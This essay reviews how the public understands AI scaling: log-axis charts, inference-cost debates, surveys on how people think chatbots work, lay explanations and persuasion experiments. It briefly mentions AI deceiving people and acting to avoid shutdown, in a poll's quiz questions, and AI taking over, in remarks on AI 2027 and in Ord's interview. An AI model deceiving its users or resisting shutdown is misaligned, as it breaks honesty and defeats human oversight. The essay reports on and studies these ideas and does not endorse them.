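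Even people who work with exponential growth can miss errors in very large numbers. The University of Kansas news release *People underestimate AI capabilities due to ‘exponential growth bias,’ study finds* (April 2024) quotes a researcher who says that doubling a penny 64 times gives "more than 184 billion dollars". The correct figure is about 184 quadrillion dollars, a million times as much. The error is easy to miss because the digits are right and only the name of the magnitude is wrong.

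### From pandemic charts to AI

That release describes a rare set of experiments on exponential growth bias and AI. In *Unaware and Unaccepting*, Meikle and Bonner ran two experiments with several hundred Americans. They report that the bias leads people to underestimate AI's capabilities, and that people resist the unwelcome implications of rapid progress even when they have predicted the growth rate themselves. The second finding goes beyond the pandemic studies and, if it holds up, suggests that correcting someone's arithmetic may not change their conclusion. However, underestimation is harder to establish for future AI than for past virus cases, which researchers can look up.

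The release mentions no charts, and experiments in which non-specialists read charts of AI progress are hard to find, so the claim that people misread compute charts as they misread COVID-19 charts is an inference. The inference is strong for the basic errors. People who took a point halfway between 100 and 1,000 on a logarithmic scale to be 500 would presumably make the same mistake between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵, and an unfamiliar unit is unlikely to help them.

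The comparison between COVID-19 charts and AI compute charts is much weaker for attitudes than for comprehension. A case of COVID-19 is itself a harm, so someone who underestimates the number of cases underestimates the damage. Training compute could lead to harm only through a series of disputed steps, so a person could read the chart perfectly and reasonably feel no more worried. Even for COVID-19, the choice between a linear and a logarithmic axis had small or inconsistent effects on worry and policy views. It would therefore be rash to claim that logarithmic AI charts are making the public either complacent or afraid.

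### When the logarithmic axis runs along the bottom

The pandemic charts all had a logarithmic vertical axis. Some of the best-known AI charts have a logarithmic horizontal axis instead, so a straight line means something quite different on them. Toby Ord explains the difference in Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) and proposes the name "log-x chart" for the second kind.

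| Logarithmic axis | What a straight rising line means | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Equal steps along the bottom add equal amounts | Distance travelled at a steady speed |
| Vertical | Equal steps along the bottom multiply the quantity | Training compute by year |
| Horizontal | Each equal gain costs a multiple of the last | Test score by compute spent |

Ord's example is the chart OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. One panel plots o1's score on a mathematics competition against the compute used in training, and the other plots it against inference compute. Both panels show compute on a logarithmic axis, and in both the score climbs in a roughly straight line, which many people took as a sign of healthy, steady progress. Suppose answering a question costs $1 at a score of 20%, and every tenfold increase in spending adds 20 points. Going from 20%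 to 40% then has the same width on the chart as going from 60% to 80%, but the first step costs an extra $9 per question and the second an extra $900.

A reader who treats a logarithmic axis as an ordinary one will underestimate growth on a chart of compute by year and overestimate the return on spending when the x-axis is logarithmic. Someone who has learned only that logarithmic charts make growth look less dramatic would therefore draw the wrong conclusion from OpenAI's log-x chart.

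Ord also points out that crude methods can produce the same straight line. *Large Language Monkeys* ran models on the same problems up to thousands of times and kept the best answer. On a chart with a logarithmic x-axis, the results look fairly straight between scores of about 20% and 80%. Ord guesses that o1 does better than this brute-force method, but OpenAI's chart offers little evidence either way because its axis has no numbers.

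Ord's second example is o3, the successor to o1, on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people. The o1 models scored up to 32%, and months later o3 scored up to 88%. But the best o3 result used more than 1,000 times as much inference compute as the cheapest o1 result and cost about $3,000 a puzzle, while an untrained person would solve one for $3. The cost ranges of the o1 and o3 results don't overlap, so the chart doesn't allow a like-for-like comparison. Ord estimated that costs were falling about fourfold a year, at which rate a thousandfold gap would take five years to close. He therefore saw the chart as a preview of about five years of progress, not the result of three months. Epoch AI has since estimated that costs fall five- to tenfold a year, which would close the gap in three to just over four years. His five-year figure may therefore be too high, but his warning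 about the chart still holds.

Later critics have accepted the arithmetic but questioned what rising costs mean. Greenblatt (2026), in *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, separates using more compute on the same task from using more because the task is larger. For example, a model that does a one-hour task for $10 costs a tenth as much as a person who earns $100 an hour. If the model later does a ten-hour task for $100, the bill is ten times larger, but the model still costs a tenth as much as the person. If it instead needs $100 to do the one-hour task more reliably, it costs as much as the person, and no company can repeat that kind of increase for long.

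Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, suspects that most progress in 2025 came from models doing larger tasks, not from spending more on the same ones. He allows for exceptions, such as the gold-medal results at the mathematical olympiad, where running the models probably cost far more relative to the human cost. His charts illustrate the idea with invented data, so they support the distinction but not the claim about 2025. Ord replied that there probably is a harmless and a problematic kind of scaling, but he wasn't sure Greenblatt had drawn the line between them in the right place. He added that the most cost-effective point for newer models seemed to be getting more expensive, even per hour of human work. Greenblatt objected that Ord's curves came from cutting models off partway through a task, which makes the models look worse on small budgets than they need to be.

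Later measurements support parts of both positions. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that the returns to inference compute diminish and then level off for models from every period it covers, as Ord's argument would suggest. But larger models gain more from each extra token on long, hard tasks, so some of the additional spending does buy bigger pieces of work. *Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that newer models can use large budgets to solve problems they cannot solve with small ones. It recommends showing a model's ability across a range of budgets and comparing generations at equal budgets, much as Ord had asked. Such a chart would be fairer, but it would have several curves above a logarithmic horizontal axis, a format that none of the reading experiments tested.

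## What the public believes about how AI is built

Surveys suggest that most Americans can read a chart of training compute correctly but have no idea what training is. Little of the evidence comes from other countries.

In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, a think tank, and the polling firm Tavern Research asked 2,301 US adults factual questions about chatbots. They released the full dataset, which Punya Mishra of Arizona State University analysed in *How do people think AI works?* (2026). He reports that 86% knew that chatbots write and answer questions with text, but only 39% knew that AI systems learn to write by reading huge amounts of text from books, websites and articles. Another 33% thought programmers had written down rules for writing, and 23% thought people had typed in answers to millions of questions.

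Respondents were also asked what the AI is doing when it responds to a prompt. The most popular answer, at 45%, was that it looks up the exact answer in a database. Only 28% said it guesses the next words from learned patterns, while 21% said it follows a script of prewritten responses and 6% said a person in the background writes each answer. These shares add up to 100%, so respondents apparently couldn't say "don't know", and some must have guessed. Random guessing would give each answer 25%, so the 28% probably includes many people who didn't know. The 45% is better evidence of a real belief because it is far above 25%.

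Using chatbots doesn't seem to correct the belief. Among regular users, 27% chose word prediction and 44% chose the database. But frequent users and college graduates did better on the question about learning, so they may know that the model was trained on a great deal of text but not know how it uses that text.

People can easily come to think of a chatbot as a database, because many chatbots search the web before they answer and search engines now put AI summaries above their results. Some explanations also encourage this belief. Morning Consult's *Mistrust and Misunderstanding* (2023), a pollster's report on AI in search, describes language models as "systems that use massive databases of existing information to predict and create content".

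### What more computing power would mean

A scaling argument starts from the claim that a model trained with more compute makes better predictions. Whether that sounds plausible depends on what a person thinks the machine is doing. The last column of this table is reasoning, not survey data:

| What people think AI does when it answers | Share | What more computing power would then bring |
|---|---|---|
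| Looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Faster lookup, or room for more answers |
| Guesses the next words from learned patterns | 28% | Perhaps better guesses |
| Follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Nothing, unless someone writes more scripts |
| Passes on what a person writes | 6% | Nothing |

Someone who pictures AI as a database might hear that developers may use 3,000 times today's compute by 2030 and reasonably conclude that answers will arrive sooner. They might also correctly expect the system to store more facts, since larger models generally do. But a database doesn't contain solutions to new olympiad problems, and this picture gives them no reason to expect more compute to produce abilities that nobody put in. Most arguments about AI risk concern such abilities.

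Some people believe that programmers write the rules an AI follows. If that were true, progress would depend on how fast programmers work, and a dangerous ability would exist only if somebody had written it. A related belief is common. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 2,519 adults for the University of Wisconsin–Madison in October 2025. In that survey, 41.5% at least somewhat agreed that generative AI systems "can only do what humans tell them to do", and 33% disagreed. The statement is ambiguous, since some people may only have meant that a chatbot waits for a prompt. Anyone who meant it literally has already ruled out loss of control before any discussion of compute.

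People who correctly say that a chatbot guesses the next word may still conclude that it can only ever imitate, because guessing sounds feeble. To see why scale might matter, they also need to know that good guesses can require skill. For example, predicting the last line of a mathematical proof is much easier for a system that can follow the proof.

### Familiar words with technical meanings

In the Searchlight survey, 51% of respondents knew that "hallucination" means an AI making things up. Another 21% took the word in its everyday sense and thought the AI "creates images in its mind", and 18% thought too many questions had overwhelmed it.

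More people know that AI can be wrong than know the term "hallucinating". In the Wisconsin survey, 74% agreed that an AI might be wrong even when it gives a definitive answer, but only 40% said they knew what people mean when they say AI is hallucinating. Some people agree with almost any survey statement, which could inflate the 74%. However, 68% disagreed that an AI connected to the internet will never make things up, so the knowledge seems real.

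Nobody appears to have tested the vocabulary of scaling in the same way, but it has the same weakness because its main terms are ordinary English words.

Developers who pre-train a language model choose the text and the measure of error, but they often find out only afterwards what the model can do. The word "training" suggests more control than this, since someone who trains nurses decides what the nurses will learn. A reader who has that kind of training in mind will assume that a model can help with a cyberattack only if somebody taught it to. Eom and colleagues put "learn" in quotation marks when they described AI to their respondents, which warns people that the word isn't quite literal but doesn't explain what it means.

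"Law" has two everyday senses, and neither fits the term "scaling law." One is a law of physics, which always holds. The other is a statute, and because the EU and California have passed laws containing compute thresholds, an article on AI policy can easily use both senses in one paragraph. The physical sense is probably more misleading. It makes a forecast look more certain than it is, and it lets a critic seem to refute the forecast merely by pointing out that a scaling law is not a law of physics.

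In business, "scaling" a product usually means selling it to more customers, so "scaling AI" can sound like putting the same chatbot in more offices. Researchers use the phrase to mean building a larger model and training it on more text. "Compute" is rarely used as a noun outside the industry. The nearest familiar term, "computing power", brings to mind a faster laptop that opens the same file sooner. People who already think of AI as a database would not learn otherwise from the word "compute".

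### Feeling informed and being informed

Most surveys measure how much people say they have heard about AI or how confident they feel, not what they know. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults from February 2026. It found that 96% had heard at least a little about AI and 48% had heard a lot, up from 26% in 2022. About one in five were very or extremely confident in their ability to use a chatbot. People can have heard a lot about AI and feel confident using it and still hold the database picture, which was about as common among regular users as among everyone else.

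Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Respondents rated their own knowledge and judged whether AI can already do things such as translate correctly or deceive people. The pollsters used 16 such judgements to place 24% of adults in a high-knowledge group, 61% in a moderate one and 15% in a low one.

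People's ratings of their own AI knowledge did not predict these scores well. Among high scorers, 45% called their knowledge basic and 35% called it a working knowledge. Low scorers rated themselves somewhat lower, with 35% calling their knowledge basic, 24% calling it a working knowledge, and 13% saying they had none. High scorers used AI about as often as adults in general.

On several questions, people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge answered much like people who did badly on the quiz. These are the shares who thought that something would prevent the development of advanced AI:

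| Group | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| High quiz score | 8% | 15% |
| Moderate quiz score | 16% | 24% |
| Low quiz score | 26% | 31% |
| Claims advanced or expert knowledge | 25% | 36% |

Both groups were also unusually willing to support unrestricted development, at 46% of the self-described experts and 39% of the low scorers. Some of this may be careless answering, since a person who clicks through an online survey without reading it can easily claim expertise and fail a quiz. The self-described experts' favourite policy was regulation like that for medicines, so some of them probably supported both strict regulation and unrestricted development.

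A more serious limitation is that the quiz covers what AI can do rather than how developers build it. Its questions include whether AI can deceive people and whether it can act to avoid being shut down. People who know about those abilities have probably followed the news about AI's dangers. Among high scorers, 79% called human extinction a good reason not to build superhuman AI, compared with 48% of low scorers, but part of that gap may come from the choice of quiz questions.

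In *What Does the Public Think About AI?*, a review of research mainly from North America and Europe, Dreksler, Law and colleagues (2025) concluded that people who understand more about AI are often more optimistic, though they can also be more worried about certain risks. But many studies rely on people's own ratings of their knowledge. In a Swedish survey reported in *When Will AI Transform Society?*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) found that people who rated their knowledge highly had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics who expected little from AI, good or bad. In the Bryson Gillette poll, people who claimed to know more were more enthusiastic, while those who did better when tested were more cautious. The link between understanding and optimism may therefore depend partly on the use of self-reported knowledge. Dreksler and colleagues list the shortage of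 validated measures among the field's main gaps.

Loakman and Lin (2026), in *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, cite a 2020 Australian survey in which most participants understood AI well enough even if they said they lacked knowledge. Their own study compares 76 AI practitioners with 212 members of the public, but it can't show which group knew more. They asked everyone how familiar they were with technical matters such as neural networks, used the ratings to screen out practitioners with little knowledge, and did not report the scores.

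Loakman and Lin found that 83% of their public respondents thought AI was having a negative effect on society, compared with 46% of practitioners. They argue that the public needs to become better informed, but that doesn't follow from their results. They recruited people through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, and 30% of the public respondents worked in technology. Practitioners also earn their living from AI, so their more positive view could reflect their interests as much as their knowledge.

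### Officials

There is less evidence about the people who make AI policy. For *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (2025), Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed about 500 elected county, municipal and township officials in spring 2022 and a similar number a year later. Among the officials, 52% felt too poorly informed to make decisions about AI, and 30% felt adequately informed.

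ChatGPT came out between the two surveys. Officials' support for regulating AI rose from 56% to 74%, and the share who expected AI's overall effect up to 2100 to be negative rose from 35% to 55%. Many officials had evidently formed views on the long-term future of a technology they didn't feel equipped to make decisions about. Most (57%) also thought they were unlikely to have to make such decisions within the next few years, which gave them little reason to study AI.

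These are also self-ratings, and they are more than three years old. Hatz and colleagues suggest that later surveys ask officials which areas, including technical ones, they feel least informed about. They did not survey state or federal legislators, who write compute thresholds into law. No comparable test of legislators' knowledge is easy to find. The loose wording in the California Legislature's analysis of SB 53, and Brookings' mistake about which models the law covers, suggest that one would be worthwhile.

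### When people expect advanced AI, and why

People have formed expectations about AI without knowing how it works. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025), a summary of the Bryson Gillette poll, reports that 49% of adults expected expert-level AI within two years and 49% expected superhuman AI within five.

Respondents gave those answers after reading that several large companies were working on expert-level AI, and that many researchers thought the step from there to superhuman AI could take months or even weeks. The list of possible answers also began with "already exists", so the first 49% may include people who thought today's chatbots qualify.

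Swedes who answered a different question in 2024 were far more doubtful. Fors Connolly and colleagues found that only 28% of 1,026 respondents thought AI would ever lead to computers or robots that could do all types of jobs as well as people, and the typical estimate was more than 20 years away. "All types of jobs" includes plumbing and nursing, while the American description listed intellectual work such as research, law and software. The differences in wording and year could explain much of the gap, so the two surveys are not good evidence that Americans expect much more of AI than Swedes do.

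More of the Swedes, 34%, expected superintelligent machines beyond human control, so at least one in twenty must have expected machines that nobody can control but that can't do every job. This view is consistent, since a superintelligent program might be unable to do physical work. But most forecasters treat human-level AI as a step towards superintelligence, and these respondents were probably judging each scenario separately.

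Views on the pace of AI are more settled. About two-thirds of Americans told Gottfried and colleagues that AI is advancing too quickly, and only 2% said too slowly. This opinion hardly depends on how much people have heard about AI. Among adults under 30, 61% had heard a lot, compared with 36% of those aged 65 and over, yet between 61% and 65% of every age group thought AI was moving too fast. Men had heard more than women but were less likely to think it was moving too fast.

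These views seem to rest largely on experience and news. In a poll by Quinnipiac University (2026), a slight majority said that AI was developing faster than they had expected, which people can judge from memory. Rainie (2025), in *Close encounters of the AI kind*, found that 49% of people who use language models consider the models smarter than themselves. Detailed reading plays a smaller part. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2025), in *What Web Browsing Data Tells Us About How AI Appears Online*, examined a month of Americans' browsing and found that about six in ten had visited a search page with an AI summary, but visits to in-depth content about AI were relatively rare. Most adults in the Bryson Gillette poll got their information about AI from sources such as social media and traditional news.

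Many of the public's worries about AI don't depend on a forecast. Pew Research Center (2025) found that 57% of Americans rated AI's risks to society as high. When those people explained why in their own words, they most often mentioned AI weakening human skills and connections. A parent who has watched a child hand homework to a chatbot can reach that view without knowing about scaling laws. The view that AI is advancing "too quickly" is similar, because it compares AI's pace with society's ability to cope. People can judge that ability for themselves, and 67% have little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI effectively.

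Someone who expects expert-level AI within two years but doesn't know what makes AI improve must be relying on other people's forecasts or extrapolating from their own experience with AI. Such extrapolation has worked fairly well lately, and better than some expert scepticism, but it gives no warning of a change of pace. If developers ran out of training text or found a much cheaper way to train, a person relying on experience would notice only after the products had changed.

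### Whether anyone has asked about compute

No published survey appears to have asked the public what training compute is or what a scaling law predicts. Dreksler and colleagues describe the largest collection of past questions, a database of about 1,800 survey questions on AI from 218 studies, but it ends in 2023 and so can't confirm this. The closest recent surveys ask about hardware. Hatz and colleagues asked local officials about subsidies for making computer chips and advanced AI hardware in the United States, which is a question about industrial policy.

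Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists every AI question from two national surveys, and the one closest to training compute is about data centres. In June and July 2026, 61% of Americans opposed new data centres in their area, up from 49% in February and March. Although data centres house the compute, this opposition probably reflects views about having the buildings nearby rather than views about scaling. The share who expected AI to have a negative effect on the country barely changed over the same months, going from 42% to 39%, and people who never used AI opposed data centres only slightly more than heavy users did.

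Pollsters could tell people that a company has trained a new chatbot with ten times as much computing power as its last one, then ask whether they expect it to be faster, store more answers, do new things, or none of these. Asking this alongside the Searchlight question would show whether people who picture a database expect more compute to bring only speed and storage.

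## Explanations written for non-specialists and tests of their effect

Writers have explained scaling to the public with charts, comparisons to animal brains and schoolchildren, and a story about runaway AI. One video has passed ten million views. Researchers have tested very few of these explanations, and no published experiment appears to have checked whether an explanation of scaling makes people better at judging a forecast. The closest experiments measured worry, trust or confidence.

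### Large numbers in familiar units

*Scaling up*, from Our World in Data, explains the three inputs to a model (data, parameters and compute) with a short text and a chart for each. The record of training data begins in 1950 with Theseus, a robotic mouse that Claude Shannon built to remember its way through a maze. Theseus had 40 data points, one for each wall. Its author, Veronika Samborska, then compares modern totals with things readers know. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on about 3 billion words, fewer than the English Wikipedia contains, and GPT-4 on nearly 10 trillion, the equivalent of more than 2,000 Wikipedias. A single high-end graphics card running at full speed would have taken about 45,000 years to complete the largest training run of the time.

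Samborska also explains why the three inputs grow together. More text contains more patterns, a model needs more parameters to capture them, and more parameters take more calculation. Readers get a sound idea of how fast AI systems have grown and why the growth is expensive.

But all three charts show only what goes into a model. The article has no chart of loss or test scores against compute, so readers have to take Samborska's word that bigger systems tend to perform better, which is the claim that forecasts depend on most. Her main example is three-digit addition, which early language models struggled with and larger ones handled easily. She calls this an abrupt leap, and leaves to a footnote the objection that the choice of measure can make gradual progress look sudden.

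Familiar units can also mislead. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, by the blogger foxphilip, explains METR's time horizons to policymakers in plain steps and warns them to watch the slope rather than the latest point. The post then extends the trend from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours and projects that, if the horizon keeps doubling every seven months, models will manage tasks lasting a week in 2028, a month in 2029 and a year in 2031. Those dates fit a week of 168 hours. But METR measures the time people spend working, and a working week is about 40 hours, which the same trend would reach more than a year sooner. A policymaker who planned around 2028 would therefore be misled by the word "week", even though the chart contains no error. Faisal's account has leading models already at a working week in November 2026.

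### Brains and schoolchildren

Charts of inputs don't say how capable a model of a given size will be. Comparisons with brains and children try to supply this.

In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Holden Karnofsky offers a "layperson-compatible" summary of a long technical report by Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR. Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker Karnofsky helped run at the time, produced the report. In it, Cotra tries to estimate when someone will be able to afford to train an AI that can do the hardest things people do, such as original scientific research.

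He starts with training, which he describes as trial and error on a huge scale, such as showing a network a million labelled photographs of dogs and cats. The cost depends on the size of the network and on how long each attempt takes. Nobody knows how large a network would have to be for scientific research, so Cotra uses the human brain as a guide. She treats each synapse, a connection between nerve cells, as equivalent to one parameter, and then multiplies by ten in case artificial networks are less efficient:

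| | Synapses or parameters | Share of the human brain |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 0.2% |
| Mouse brain | 1 trillion | 1% |
| Human brain | 100 trillion | 100% |
| Network able to do the hardest human work | 1,000 trillion | 1,000% |

When Karnofsky wrote in 2021, training a network of that size on long tasks would have cost about a million trillion dollars, far more than all the wealth in the world. But computing keeps getting cheaper and AI companies keep getting richer. The forecast date is when they can afford the training. Cotra's report put the chance of this happening at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100.

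Unlike *Scaling up*, this explanation takes the reader from an amount of compute to a date, and Karnofsky lists the assumptions on the way. He says that expert reviewers most disputed the assumption about how long each attempt has to be. Giving a model a million tries at writing a whole essay costs far more than giving it a million tries at writing the next sentence, but a model that writes the next sentence well may be able to write the essay anyway. If scientific research can be broken up in the same way, Cotra's estimate of the cost is much too high. A reader with no technical training can follow this dispute and see that a lower cost would make the date earlier.

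The brain comparison is easier to misread. By this count GPT-3 was smaller than a mouse's brain, yet it wrote paragraphs of English. Karnofsky compares this to a person writing with no more than a second's thought for each word. Readers who took "mouse-sized" to mean "as clever as a mouse" would have badly underestimated GPT-3. He also reprints the report's chart of probabilities without explaining its separate curves. In the title of his follow-up, Karnofsky describes the method as "bounding, not pinpointing" the date, but 2055 is much easier to remember than a set of bounds.

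Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Situational Awareness*, uses schoolchildren. Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, matches three of the company's models to stages of school:

| Model | Training compute | School stage | What impressed people at the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (2019) | 4 × 10²¹ FLOP | Preschooler | A few plausible sentences |
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3 × 10²³ FLOP | Elementary schooler | Simple stories, very basic arithmetic |
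| GPT-4 (2023) | 8 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP | Smart high-schooler | Working code, high scores in school exams |

He then counts factors of ten. Growth of about 3.2 times a year is half a factor of ten. He estimates that training compute has grown at that rate and that better algorithms have added as much again, so effective compute grows tenfold a year. Like counting doublings, this helps readers because they only have to add. It also lets him put hardware and algorithms on one scale, unlike charts of raw compute. He concludes that AI will make another jump as large as the one from preschooler to high-schooler by the end of 2027, and that models could then do the work of an AI researcher. He writes that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph".

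Counting factors of ten can also hide large differences, because a tenfold discrepancy is hard to notice when it appears as the difference between a 4 and a 5. Growing tenfold each year for four years gives a total of 10,000 times, but Aschenbrenner projects growth of about 100,000 times over four years. Most of the gap arises because the end of 2027 is nearly five years after GPT-4's release.

The weakest part of the argument is the column of school stages. Aschenbrenner calls the analogy "highly imperfect", and Lawfare, a website on law and national security, calls it the first "leap of faith" in his case. Other people can check his compute figures against Epoch AI's, but the school stages are his own judgement and depend on which ability he considers. GPT-4 beat most high-schoolers in exams, but on METR's measure it had a time horizon of about four minutes, while a bright high-schooler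 can keep a project going for weeks. His prediction of the next jump also assumes that each tenfold increase is worth a fixed number of school years, which no one has shown.

He argues in a footnote that test scores also improve steadily with scale, and that showing this is "usually just a matter of finding the right log-log graph". That may be true of past results, but a forecaster has to choose the graph before seeing the results.

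The school comparison works better on the narrower question of whether a shortage of text will stop progress. Aschenbrenner compares training to studying a dense mathematics textbook. In ordinary training, a model skims the book once, while a student reads a few pages, discusses them, tries the exercises, fails and tries again. If developers can get models to practise in a similar way, the models may learn much more from the same text. The comparison makes the proposed solution easy to understand but doesn't show that it works, and Aschenbrenner says the companies keep their results private.

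### A story and its audience

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month story about the next few years of AI, published in 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group led by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. In it, AI systems take over more and more AI research, so each generation helps build the next one faster.

A story is good at explaining this kind of feedback. It can also show people making decisions under pressure, such as a company that fears a rival will overtake it, which a chart of compute doesn't show. But it can't easily show how likely each event is. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* refers readers to two separate forecasts for the group's reasons. One explains why AI might start improving itself within two to ten years, and the other explains why this would greatly increase what it can do. Someone who reads only the story doesn't see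 the evidence for the sequence of events it describes.

Readers may not be able to tell a prediction from a recommendation. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) introduce an interview with Kokotajlo about the group's newer scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, a proposal for what governments and companies should do.

Most people who know *AI 2027* probably encountered it on YouTube. 80,000 Hours' *The AI 2027 scenario and what it means* (2025) announced a video version and said it was time for "the broader public to enter the conversation". 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice with a focus on AI risk, had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. By December 2025, it reported 8.9 million views and 1.4 million hours of viewing, at a cost of about $160,000 including staff time, or 11 cents per hour of viewing. It later reported more than 10 million views. The makers credit the cinematic production, the presenter,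 the topic and people's willingness to keep watching a story.

On average, people watched 29% of the video, or about nine and a half minutes. According to the transcript in Coconote's *AI 2027 Scenario Overview*, the video opens with praise for the researchers and a list of what Kokotajlo correctly predicted in 2021, including the rise of chatbots and training runs costing $100 million. Viewers who left early had heard a sensible reason to listen to him, but much less about why AI might improve so quickly.

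80,000 Hours also links to a critic, Matt Reardon, whose main complaint is that the video doesn't make an argument. Some commenters objected that language models are just "prediction tools" and can't reach superintelligence. An explanation of scaling would have to answer that objection, and the video evidently hadn't done so for those viewers. The team seems to have accepted part of the criticism, because it said that in a later video it wanted to go through at least one whole argument about losing control of AI.

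No one knows how much viewers learned from the videos. The makers say they lack good data on who is watching or whether the videos change what people do. Their estimates of the value of an hour of viewing range from a third to a three-hundredth of the value of an hour spent reading their website.

### Putting a price on the chart

Toby Ord's 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours is meant for people who have already heard that scaling works. The host, Rob Wiblin, says he wants to explain recent developments so that "almost everyone can understand" them. Ord does this by asking what resources each improvement requires.

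He compares pre-training to sending an employee through high school and university, and inference compute to giving that employee more time on a job. An early language model had to write a client report in a single draft. A model that can use ten or a hundred times as much compute can draft the report, criticise it and rearrange it before anyone sees it. A company pays for the schooling once but pays for the extra hours on every report.

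Ord and Wiblin discuss a possibility that the other explanations mostly leave out, which is that a very capable AI might arrive years before many people can afford to use it. Ord imagines a system that would have cost $1 an hour if bigger training runs had produced it, but might cost $10,000 an hour if the developer has to get the same ability from inference compute. Wiblin adds that such a system would be too expensive to run in large numbers, so it would be less able to take over, and researchers could study it before it became cheap. Ord agrees, though he expects prices to fall. At the rates Epoch AI has estimated, a 10,000-fold difference would disappear in four to six years.

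In the interview, Ord says that halving "the amount of this error that's remaining" takes a million times as much compute. A listener would naturally take this to mean the error that a better model could still remove, but the figure applies to the whole loss. Halving the removable part takes only 50 to 90 times as much compute. Few listeners could know that the interview makes scaling sound far less promising than this smaller figure would.

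### Reactions to a date

In March 2024 the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested how 2,440 US adults reacted to forecasts of "transformative AI" that would replace many workers. They randomly assigned people to read that it would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, or to a control group that saw no date. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), which reproduces the study's abstract, says that shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss. Nor did they increase support for a universal basic income, limits on automation or money for retraining. Taken together, the three forecast groups were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy views did not differ.

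A news release, UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised people's worry about job loss. Menon and Zhang suggest that a distant date may have seemed more credible, but they did not test how credible people found the forecasts. A significant result for only one date also doesn't show that the dates had different effects. The release says elsewhere that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, which conflicts with the abstract.

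The experiment tests how people react to an expert forecast, not whether they understand the reasons for it. The texts said that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to replace software engineers, teachers, nurses and others. As the release describes them, the texts gave no argument for why this should happen in 2026 rather than 2060, so participants could only decide whether to believe the experts. Participants who were unconcerned by the 2026 date had not necessarily misunderstood anything. The result therefore can't show whether people who had understood an argument about scaling would respond differently.

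In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) tested written arguments on 111 AI experts rather than on non-specialists. Each expert read one of four texts, including an extract from *Situational Awareness* and, as a baseline, a WIRED article that didn't mention existential risk. They rated nine statements about AI before and after reading, and none of the texts changed their answers significantly. The effect of the *Situational Awareness* extract was not clearly different from that of the WIRED article. Only 87 people reached the last part of the survey, or about 22 per text, so the study could have detected only large effects.

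One expert objected to the argument from factors of ten, comparing it to the idea that a chip with as many transistors as the brain has neurons will be as intelligent as a person. Another wrote that the text's author would "extrapolate naively from a graph", and that trends cannot predict the future. That last claim is too strong, since the trend in training compute has held for years, but the same expert made a better point that extrapolation can miss a plateau that would slow or stop progress. Field published only selected comments, so they don't show how common either objection was.

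A null result is easier to interpret if the experiment could have detected a change. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) mainly compares human-like and neutral descriptions of AI, but it also includes a group that reads articles about severe risks to society, to test whether a single reading session can shift people's views at all. Field's survey had no such check.

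### Feeling sure and being able to judge

Simple explanations can make readers overconfident, a danger psychologists call the easiness effect. In a 2017 study by Lisa Scharrer and colleagues, people without specialist training read scientific articles written either for the public or for experts. After reading the popular articles, they agreed more with the claims and were more confident in their own judgement. Some of that confidence is reasonable, because people who can follow an article are better able to judge its claims. But a simple article leaves out complications that would have shown readers how much they still don't know, so they may feel less need to consult an expert.

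People also overestimate how much they already understand. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper about people who seek advice from language models, describes Rozenblit and Keil's work on the "illusion of explanatory depth". Participants felt they knew how everyday things such as zips and bicycles worked, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain the mechanism in detail.

The same paper cites a study by Chromik and colleagues that is more closely related to AI. Participants saw explanations of a model's decisions and felt that they understood how it behaved, but they did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases. This is evidence that people can feel informed without being able to use the information, although the study concerned a single model's decisions, not trends across many models.

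Much research on explanations measures only whether people feel they understand. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) reports a study in which 128 people rated charts meant to show how an AI model reaches its decisions, with and without a written explanation from a language model. With an explanation, the odds of a higher rating were 1.9 times as high for understanding and 1.6 times as high for trust. The gains were largest among people who had felt they understood least. These results don't distinguish explanations that were helpful from ones that were merely fluent.

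A talk at Harvard in March 2026 raises the same problem with an argument about AI risk. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spent an hour presenting and defending the case in his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the physicist Greg Kestin put counterarguments to him. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, compare what 89 members of the audience thought before and after. They asked for the probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly severe loss of power if companies proceed largely unimpeded:

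| Familiarity with the topic | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

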